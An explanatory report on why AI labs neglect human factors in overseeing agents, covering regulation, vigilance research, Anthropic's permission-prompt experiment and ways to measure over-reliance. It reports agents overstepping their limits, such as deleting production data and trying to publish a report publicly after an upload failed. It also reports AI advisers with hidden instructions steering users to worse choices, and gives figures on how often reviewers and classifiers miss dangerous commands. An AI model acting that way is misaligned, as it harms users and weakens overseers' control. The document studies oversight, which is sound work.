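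One appendix to the code could still require labs to test their human overseers. It requires labs to evaluate how far their safety mitigations "work as planned", in more depth the more they rely on them. A lab that justified a release partly by citing its human reviewers would then need evidence that those reviewers catch problems. This is probably the best current legal argument for testing overseers, but it depends on interpretation, because the appendix is about evaluating models and does not mention testing the people who oversee them.

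California's SB 53 leaves more to the labs. In the preamble to *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature gives greater transparency as the aim and acknowledges that safety will also depend partly on developers taking due care. Under the main duty, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework describing its approach to subjects such as industry standards and risk thresholds.

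SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions human oversight. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind involves a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law does not appear to require developers to test whether their oversight is meaningful. A lab that promised such tests in its framework would have to carry them out, which might give its lawyers a reason to leave the promise out.

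None of these rules clearly requires a lab to test its overseers, as this explanation predicts. But labs were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities before SB 53, when governance of frontier AI rested largely on voluntary commitments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Something else must explain why they volunteered for that work but did so little on human factors.

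Cars raise a similar difficulty. Researchers have studied extensively how automation affects drivers, even though no regulator has to approve the automation first. A legal requirement may therefore affect whether specialists can delay a product more than whether anyone does the research.

### AI safety hires from machine learning

AI safety grew largely out of machine learning. Researchers trained in that field may hire others with the same training and choose problems they already know how to solve. If so, we would expect safety work to consist mainly of experiments on models, and job requirements to favour people who have run them.

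Carden, an ergonomist at the Australian workplace regulator WorkSafe Victoria, co-wrote the 2023 paper with Salmon and eight others. He wrote that efforts to control AI risk remained mostly within computer science and that the developers leading them stood to profit from AI. Salmon felt that people in AI safety did not fully understand what human factors specialists do or could do.

Formal requirements also favor people who have worked on evaluating models. Anthropic asks that its outside reviewers have experience testing models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* suggests qualifications for evaluation teams, including having designed a published method for evaluating models.

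However, under the code, evaluation teams should also know about the specific danger they are testing for. A lab testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon needs people who know biology, so it has to look beyond machine learning. It could also look for people who know about vigilance and workload if it thought testing for a danger required them.

Some of the labs' own staff have also made the case for social scientists, including Irving and Askell at OpenAI in 2019, so ignorance is unlikely to be the whole answer, at least at OpenAI. There appears to be no public data on what the labs' safety staff studied or whom hiring managers turned down, so the explanation is plausible but rests mostly on impressions.

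### The discipline stayed away

Human factors specialists have criticised their own field for its absence. An article in the journal *Ergonomics* called the discipline "strangely quiet". Catherine Burns worried in 2023 that the field was "not part of the conversation", and told her colleagues they could not wait for AI developers to ask for help, because the developers would come up with their own answers. She wanted human factors students to take courses in AI and machine learning, and researchers to publish outside their own journals and conferences. Salmon added that practitioners would not solve the problem by talking to each other.

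If the labs have few human factors specialists because the discipline has stayed away from frontier AI, specialists should have published little about it and made little effort to join the labs. They do seem to have published little as of 2023. Salmon and colleagues noted that human factors researchers had discussed the design of AI at length but had paid relatively little attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several labs were trying to build.

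Some human factors specialists doubted that AGI was worth their attention. Nancy Cooke thought AGI was impossible and trying to develop it was a waste of time. Neville Stanton cited predictions that it was 50 to 100 years away or would never arrive. Missy Cummings was more worried about people who believed that AGI had already arrived or was only a few years off. AI progress since then has made the long forecasts much harder to defend. A profession that held these views would have had little reason to approach companies whose stated aim it considered distant or impossible. But ten people are too few to represent the profession, and those who agreed to write about AGI were probably more interested in it than most of their colleagues.

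The profession was far from silent about AI in general. Writing for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in Federal News Network's *The imperative of AI guardrails*, Mica Endsley pointed to 40 years of research on how automation and AI affect human performance. She also set out the society's policy guidance, which would:

- label AI outputs and identify their sources;
- outlaw the use of AI for fraud;
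- reduce and expose bias;
- make developers liable for how their systems perform;
- make AI systems transparent and explainable.

These recommendations are mostly about the people who use AI products, and Endsley addressed them largely to Congress. They do not cover how many alerts a lab's analyst can review in a shift. The profession did offer advice, but a lab manager looking for practical help with oversight would have found little in it.

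It is also hard to tell cause from effect. Specialists go where the jobs are, and rules helped create those jobs in defence and medicine. If labs had advertised for people to study their reviewers, some specialists would probably have applied, even though the profession is so small. None of the ten authors described a lab that had looked for a human factors specialist and failed to find one. Their self-criticism is therefore weak evidence about the labs' hiring, though it is good evidence about the discipline's habits.

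### Its studies and standards are slow

Peter Hancock, another of the ten authors, predicted that human factors would be a "laudable, logical, but little-felt influence" on AGI however hard the profession tried. The field influences products partly through design standards. He called that process "long, tedious, and ponderous" and expected AI development to move too fast for it. He also argued that companies put profit first and drop human-centred design as soon as it seems to threaten their returns.

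Scott McLean was concerned about human factors methods. Most describe a system at one point in time, and many take a long time to carry out, especially those that cover a whole organisation. He wanted the field to use more computer simulation so that it could analyse systems that learn and change quickly.

Europe's experience supports Hancock on standards. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, more than three years after the request. The rest are still in development, and the Commission has not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models. Most of these standards are not specifically about human factors, so the delay is better evidence about standard-setting than about the discipline.

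An individual study can be much quicker. With the FDA's minimum of 15 participants and two-hour sessions, testing one group of users would take 30 hours, which a small team could finish in about a week. Recruiting people, designing the test and analysing the results would take longer, but probably weeks, not years. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a modest test of reviewers could fit into a schedule labs already have reason to plan for.

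The code also lists "human uplift studies" among its examples of evaluations. These measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task, such as planning a cyberattack. They require many of the same skills as a human factors experiment, including recruiting suitable participants and giving them realistic tasks. A lab that can run uplift studies could also test whether a reviewer notices when an agent deletes a backup.

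The pace of model releases is a more serious obstacle to studying problems that take time to develop. A one-hour test will not show what happens to reviewers who have seen almost nothing but harmless actions for three months, and by the time a longer study ends, the lab may have released another model. The new model might make fewer mistakes, which would help, or less obvious ones, which would make the old results misleading. Findings about screens, staffing and shift lengths should stay valid for longer. Slow methods can explain why standards and long studies are scarce, but not why a lab would skip a test that takes a few weeks.

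### A general-purpose model has no fixed user

The developer of a general-purpose model can't begin by describing who will use it, where, and for what, as the maker of a medical device does. One person might use the model to plan a holiday and another to write software for a hospital, and other companies build it into products the developer has never seen. If this is the main obstacle, we would expect labs to do little human factors work on their models and more on products with a definite user, such as a coding agent or augmented reality glasses.

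The labs' vacancies in consumer devices and robotics fit this only loosely, because nobody has shown how many were for human factors specialists.

The AI Act is better evidence that the lack of a fixed use matters. According to the European Parliament, the EU regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities. The duty to make human oversight effective therefore belongs to the rules on systems, while the rules for frontier models focus on what the model can do. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes the same division, covering models "and not AI systems".

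Even so, the code requires developers to explain their assumptions about how people will use a model and to run evaluations that match the expected context. A developer could make similar assumptions about the people overseeing the model.

For much human oversight, a lab would need to assume little about the users. A permission prompt in its own coding product appears on a screen that the lab designed and requires a particular decision. An analyst who reviews alerts inside the lab has a job description, a queue and a shift. The lab knows far more about this analyst than the maker of a home infusion pump knows about its customers, yet the FDA still expects the maker to test the pump with representative users. The lack of a fixed user is a real obstacle when other companies build products on a model, but it is a poor reason for a lab not to study its own reviewers.

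### Labs look for danger in the model

A lab might believe that the main danger is a model with harmful abilities or goals, so it would spend its safety budget on testing and training the model and give less attention to the people who read the alerts. If it also expected AI to take over most of the checking, it would have even less reason to improve a job that people might soon stop doing.

The rules and policies that labs follow fit this pattern. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* normally requires developers to define risk levels in terms of model capabilities, and makes other measures optional. Its list of possible causes of loss of control includes only characteristics of the model, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals. The list omits problems that could also make an operator lose control, such as having too many alerts to read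 or not knowing who may shut the model down.

Anthropic's classifier for blocking escape attempts and its plan to search its logs with AI also fit this pattern. Both may be good ideas, but they improve the software around the reviewer more than they improve the reviewer's job.

Some human factors researchers also expect people to matter less. In 2023 Gemma Read wrote that people would probably be unable to monitor or control superintelligent systems directly, and that AI might design its own interfaces. She thought workload and situation awareness might still be worth considering, but expected ideas about whole organisations and societies to become more important. Hancock imagined AI escaping human limits in attoseconds, or billionths of a billionth of a second. If a lab's leaders expect something similar, they will see a better screen for analysts as a minor concern.

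A focus on the model can explain why a lab has neglected its reviewers, but it doesn't justify doing so. Whether or not AI should eventually do the checking, labs still depend on people for now, as DeepMind did in its safety case. A lab that fears its models should also want to know how often its reviewers would catch them misbehaving.

### What accidents and liability did elsewhere

In other fields, accidents such as the wartime landing errors, the infusion pump failures and the 737 MAX crashes helped create or strengthen the role of human factors specialists. In each case, people could see the harm and trace at least part of it to a design that made mistakes likely.

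But accidents had more effect where someone already had the power to require changes. The FDA could withhold clearance from a pump, whereas the Army's specialists struggled to get their warnings about Patriot heard even after the 2003 shootdowns. If an AI lab had a serious accident tomorrow, it would probably change something, but no regulator could require a validation test before the next release.

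It might also be hard to tell that human factors had played a part. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a developer's report on a serious incident to include a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, what produced them, and any failure of the safety mitigations. An investigator could count a missed alert as a failed mitigation, but the code does not specifically require an account of what the reviewer could see or how many other alerts were waiting. Without detailed accounts like those Fitts and Jones collected from pilots, investigators are likely to blame the model or the person who approved its action.

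Liability could give labs a financial reason to collect this information. In Federal News Network, Endsley argued that developers should have to accept liability for their systems because users may not know enough about the systems' limits to compensate for them. When a user approves a harmful action after two hundred safe ones and bears the loss, the lab has little reason to find out whether anyone would have noticed the danger. A lab that has to pay for the loss itself may consider it cheap to test the approval prompt with 15 people.

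The threat of lawsuits could also make oversight worse. A lab might add more warnings and permission prompts so it could later point to the user's consent. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a related problem with Article 14, which may encourage companies to design systems whose overseers reject too many good outputs. Liability is more likely to create useful work if courts or regulators look at evidence of how people performed, not only at what the company told them.

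### How much each explanation accounts for

The lack of a legal requirement best explains why human factors findings have so little authority. The rules for AI are easy to compare with those for aircraft and medical devices, and they differ greatly. Those industries are also older and have longer records of accidents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules. But in any industry, a specialist who can only make recommendations has less power than one whose evidence a regulator expects to see.

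The labs' focus on the model probably explains their limited use of human factors methods better than the legal explanation does, because it accounts for why they voluntarily spent so much on testing models and so little on testing reviewers. The machine learning background of AI safety probably reinforced this focus. The focus and the background predict nearly the same behaviour, so the public evidence can't clearly show which matters more. The need for biologists slightly favours the focus on the model, since it suggests that labs will look outside machine learning for expertise once they accept that a risk is real.

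The discipline's slowness and the lack of a fixed user are real obstacles, but only to part of the work. A lab can still give its own analysts a realistic set of alerts and count the ones they miss.

The lack of human factors specialists at the labs is the hardest part to explain, partly because nobody has counted how many the labs employ. Human factors specialists may have stayed away, or machine learning researchers may have overlooked the discipline, but both ideas remain conjecture as explanations for hiring. Interviews with hiring managers would help, as would records of who applied and who was hired.

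Article 14 will partly test the legal explanation from December 2027. If companies that sell high-risk systems begin to hire human factors specialists while labs do not hire them for their other products, the legal explanation will be much stronger. If those companies only add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, a vague legal duty will not have been enough.

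## How well do people catch a dangerous action among hundreds of safe ones?

People are bad at catching dangerous actions when they approve an AI agent's actions one at a time while trying to get other work done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers refused a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Psychological research on similar failures helps explain this low rate and suggests which changes might raise it.

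### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to study why Royal Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. He had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional times it moved two steps instead of one. They got worse at this after about 30 minutes, so Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to half an hour (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*).

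*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research. It reports that Mackworth could reduce or prevent the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on the observer's performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling users in a manual to read every permission prompt carefully probably wouldn't help much either.

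The double step in the clock test was over in a moment, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and screening work, such as reading mammograms, in which the image remains until the expert moves on. Research on screening is therefore the closer comparison, although a screener searches a picture and a user has to understand a command.

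### Sensitivity and threshold

A person can miss a dangerous command because they can't tell it from a safe one, or because they need a lot of evidence before saying "stop". In signal detection theory, sensitivity is the ability to tell the two apart, and the criterion, or threshold, is the amount of evidence the person needs.

The theory assumes that every command makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that dangerous commands cause more suspicion on average. The reviewer refuses a command when their suspicion passes the threshold. Sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for dangerous commands and the average for safe ones, measured in standard deviations:

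d′ = z(share of dangerous commands refused) − z(share of safe commands refused)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, a reviewer who refuses 80% of dangerous commands and 20% of safe ones has a sensitivity of 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. If they get tired of blocking harmless work and raise their threshold for refusing by one standard deviation, their sensitivity stays at 1.68, but they will refuse only 3% of safe commands and catch only 44% of dangerous ones.

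Low sensitivity and an overly high threshold need different remedies. A reviewer with low sensitivity needs clearer information or better training, whereas one whose threshold is too high may understand the commands well but not expect any to be dangerous.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers' sensitivity or their threshold for reporting a signal changes during a long watch. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that thresholds rose while sensitivity stayed the same, but another pair of researchers found that sensitivity fell. In 1995 a meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions concluded that falling sensitivity was common. Critics later pointed out that observers in many such experiments raised so few false alarms that the rate had almost no room to fall. A higher threshold then reduces only correct detections, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity even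 if sensitivity hasn't changed. Klein and Feltmate accept the criticism but think it is wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

A third possibility is that people stop paying attention for a while, as when a user clicks "approve" without reading. A clearer prompt won't help until the user starts reading again.

### Why people miss rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people searching images for a target missed it more often when it was rare. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

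*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. The average effect on this threshold was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, while the effect on sensitivity was small and not statistically significant. Professional screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The direction of the effect was consistent, but its true size may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

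People seem to learn that "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every image whether they had been right, probably because most of this feedback confirmed that there had been no target. Users of a coding agent may learn the same thing, since almost everything they approve turns out to be fine. In most of the experiments, 2–5% of images contained a target. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer in ordinary coding, so the effect on users could be stronger.

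### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts and paid less attention because of "approval fatigue". By August the figure was 97%. Users rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before starting, but only 3% of individual requests.

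Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that their care had slipped as they got used to their agents. They approved prompts they recognised with little thought, and when short of time they sometimes did not check the work at all. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

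Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people were catching dangerous commands. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

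The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", in which software reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

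| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester's refusal or the classifier's block were enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

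Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that a second checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. In one of Radpour's examples, a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI system catches 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 6% of hazards will get past both (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). The same calculation for Anthropic's study predicts a combined detection rate of about 90.5%, slightly more than the actual 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. But testers added little mainly because they caught few of the commands. The calculation also assumes that testers would have behaved the same way if they had known a classifier was checking too.

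Testers got worse at catching dangerous commands as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance did not change. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation for the decline, although the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them reliable.

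Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model then graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

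This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm. Still, they are consistent with the experiment, and they come from work where mistakes could have real consequences for users.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the built-in default in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier keeps blocking its actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the experiment, because reading one important change closely is a different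 task from answering a hundred routine prompts.

### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The classifier may also do worse outside the experiment. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, cite earlier figures from Anthropic for real traffic, in which the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe ones.

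The testers had none of their own work at stake, and they might have been more careful with their own files. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made them more careful than usual. Laboratory research suggests that stakes matter, but perhaps less than how rare a target is. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offered people rewards for finding some targets and varied how often each one appeared. When the more rewarding targets were also the rarer ones, frequency had a stronger effect than reward.

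Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether some people are consistently good at catching them. With 1,053 testers, the average detection rate is precise to within about two percentage points. Anthropic also didn't report how often testers refused safe commands. *Beyond detection rate* explains that the detection rate alone can't separate poor attention from a reluctance to respond.

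The estimate of testers' sensitivity depends heavily on the missing figure, which is how often they refused safe commands. If they refused 3%, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse requests in general, their sensitivity was about 0.8 and they had trouble recognising danger. Even with a threshold that favoured neither answer, they would have caught only about 65% of dangerous commands. If they refused just one safe command in a thousand, their sensitivity was about 2.0, and they would have caught 84% with a neutral threshold. That would mean they could recognise danger fairly well but hardly ever acted on their suspicions.

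A measure of workload would also have helped explain the misses. Testers may have been concentrating on the coding task, bored by the prompts or unsure what the commands did, and each problem needs a different fix.

The experiment's most important limitation is that Anthropic tested only one kind of approval prompt. It did not compare the usual prompt with one that explained the consequences, appeared less often or covered a whole plan, so the results are strong evidence that this kind of prompt fails, but not that every kind would.

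### Fewer and clearer prompts

The most direct way to reduce the number of approval prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Anthropic found that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But a sandbox protects the user only if someone has configured it correctly, and the 84% figure doesn't measure whether people catch more of the dangerous actions.

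The remaining prompts could also be easier to understand. Most coding agents show little more than the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect of the command clear. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know whether it was safe.

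People did much better in an experiment with clearer descriptions and more frequent problems. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

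The comparison with Anthropic's 13.6% can't show how much the plain language helped. In Yan's experiment, 39% of the actions were unwanted, and 18 prompts are too few to produce the fatigue of a long coding session. Many of the unwanted actions were also harmless enough that a reasonable person might accept them. For example, 88% of people who saw every prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

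Yan's other results suggest that showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In a second group, an AI model approved eight of the safe actions itself and left the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, for people to review. People in this group still blocked only 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than those who reviewed all 18.

A third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. These rules cut the average number of prompts to 10.9, but people blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so assignment was not fully random. But the result suggests that letting users set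 their own rules may do little good if they leave most decisions for later.

### Reviewing whole plans

A person who approves a plan makes one decision instead of dozens and can see how the steps fit together. Claude Code's users reject plans much more often, which suggests that they read them.

But users may reject a plan because they want a different design or a smaller change, and Anthropic has not reported how many dangerous plans users catch. A plan also can't show everything the agent will do. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The original plan could have looked sensible. Plan review therefore needs something to stop the agent when it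 departs from the plan, such as a sandbox, a classifier or another request for approval.

### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth's results led employers and regulators to limit how long people watch for rare events. Airport baggage screeners commonly take a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and some rules for cervical cancer screening require one every 10 to 15 minutes. Evidence from real workplaces supports such strict limits less strongly.

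Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed mammograms from more than a million women in England, which 360 experts had read as part of their normal work. Screening found cancer in only 0.82% of the women. Detection did not fall as experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the same stretch, the share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also got faster, from about 74 seconds per woman to 55. In a separate study of airport security, screeners who worked for 20 minutes detected the same share of simulated threats as screeners who could continue for up to an hour and take a break when they chose.

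These experts had extensive training, controlled their own pace and had no competing task. A programmer answering permission prompts usually does have one, because each prompt interrupts their work. Rotation is also impractical for someone working alone. A lab can rotate the analysts who review its alerts if it employs enough of them, but the mammogram study suggests letting them choose their own breaks before imposing a 30-minute limit.

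### Planted test cases

Another approach is to make dangerous items less rare by adding fake ones. Many airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software immediately shows a message that it was a test. Under European Union rules, screeners who detect too few of these images must get more training and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

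Screeners at one airport caught 88% of the planted images on average. This shows trained people can regularly spot unusual items among ordinary ones, but it probably overstates how well they would catch a real weapon. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of the images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items loose in a tray and 8% for bags. In an undercover operation cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives.

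Experiments suggest that planted cases can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters that appeared in few of the displays. Adding displays that always contained a target helped the students find more of the targets in the other displays, without a measurable rise in false alarms. In one experiment, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Students improved even without feedback on the planted targets, but feedback seemed to help with the types of target planted less often.

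The improvement was largely limited to targets like the planted ones. In another experiment, students searched for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because the planted targets led people to look first at similar shapes.

Other remedies have a worse record. In earlier experiments, forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven approaches and that only a burst of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, though it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not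 improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, so a second reviewer may work as well where an organisation can afford one.

A coding agent could use planted tests much as Anthropic's vendor did. It would occasionally show the user a dangerous command that could not run, and tell them afterwards if they had approved it. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether this helps users catch real dangerous commands. The letter experiments suggest that the variety of planted commands would matter, because an agent can delete data, leak it or give itself too much access, and practice at spotting deletions may not help users spot the other two.

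The frequency of planted tests would also be a problem. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, one display in six was a test. Few programmers would tolerate that many interruptions for commands that were never going to run, especially when they can switch the prompts off. The method is better suited to a lab's own analysts, whose job is to review alerts and whose employer can decide how many tests to plant.

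## How can we tell whether people trust an AI agent too much?

A reviewer who approves nearly everything an AI agent does may trust it too much, or the agent may nearly always be right. To find out which, a lab has to compare what the reviewer accepts with what was correct. Many judgment calls have no correct answer, but researchers can still vary the agent's advice at random and measure how far people's decisions follow it.

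### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the main ways people go wrong with automated systems. Misuse is relying on a system too much, for example by not checking its output. Disuse is relying on it too little, as when a nurse silences an alarm after a week of false alarms and misses a real emergency. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without considering how well people will do the work that remains. The Army came close to this when it assumed that Patriot operators would compensate when the system misclassified aircraft.

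John Lee and Katrina See developed the idea of trust calibration in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A reviewer with 300 alerts to clear, for example, may rely on an agent they don't trust. People tend to misuse a system when they trust it more than its capabilities justify, and tend towards disuse when they trust it less.

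Lee and See also argued that trust should vary with the system's abilities. Suppose a coding agent writes good tests but is careless with databases. A reviewer who trusts it moderately on everything may have the right level of trust on average, but will waste time checking the tests and miss database mistakes.

### Why questionnaires are not enough

Asking people is the easiest way to measure their trust, but they can rate an adviser highly while it misleads them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral. Others had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and some of these were also given a set of influence tactics.

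The advisers with hidden instructions moved people towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions. Even so, 87% of people called the adviser with only the hidden instruction helpful in those decisions, and 79% said the same of the one with added tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. A lab that saw 87% of users call its agent helpful would probably not suspect a problem.

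People may also be unable or unwilling to report what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The asking price influenced both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

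### Two error rates

A better method is to give reviewers cases with known answers and count how often they accept wrong advice, which measures over-reliance, and how often they reject right advice, which measures under-reliance.

Suppose an agent is right in 90 of 100 cases. Its reviewer accepts 97% of the right answers and 86% of the wrong ones, which are close to the rates for permission prompts in Claude Code. The reviewer corrects every wrong answer they reject but replaces every right answer they reject with a wrong one.

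| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | 87.3 | 2.7 | 90 |
| Agent is wrong | 8.6 | 1.4 | 10 |

The reviewer fixes 1.4 of the agent's mistakes but introduces 2.7 new ones, so the pair ends up with 87.3 + 1.4 = 88.7 right answers, fewer than the 90 the agent would have produced alone. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 27% of the wrong answers instead of 14%.

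The overall acceptance rate would not reveal this. The reviewer accepts about 96% of answers, which seems reasonable for an agent that is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who accepted 90% of answers at random would match the agent's reliability, but the pair would get only 82 answers right.

Reviewing also gets harder to justify as the agent improves. If the agent were right in 99 of 100 cases, a reviewer who rejected 3% of right answers would throw out about three of them and could catch at most one mistake.

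These sums give every error the same weight, but some errors often do more harm than others. Refusing a safe command may waste a minute, while approving a dangerous one may destroy a company's database. If a missed mistake did ten times as much harm as a spoiled right answer, the reviewer in the example would be well worth having. A lab therefore needs both error rates and an estimate of how much harm each kind of error does.

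People can avoid over-relying on an agent when they can check its answers. In a randomised trial of a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails, Bono (2025) found that security analysts who used the agent reached more accurate verdicts than those who did not. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not tend to accept the agent's verdicts of "malicious" without scrutiny. That last finding is less reassuring because a security team usually has more to lose by wrongly accepting a verdict of "harmless". Bono also worked for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

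### When no answer is correct

Both error rates can be measured only when there is a known correct answer. When an analyst chooses between two sound statistical methods, neither choice is wrong in the way that overlooking a malicious email is, so there is no wrong advice to accept. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such cases, the agent does the coding and calculation while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

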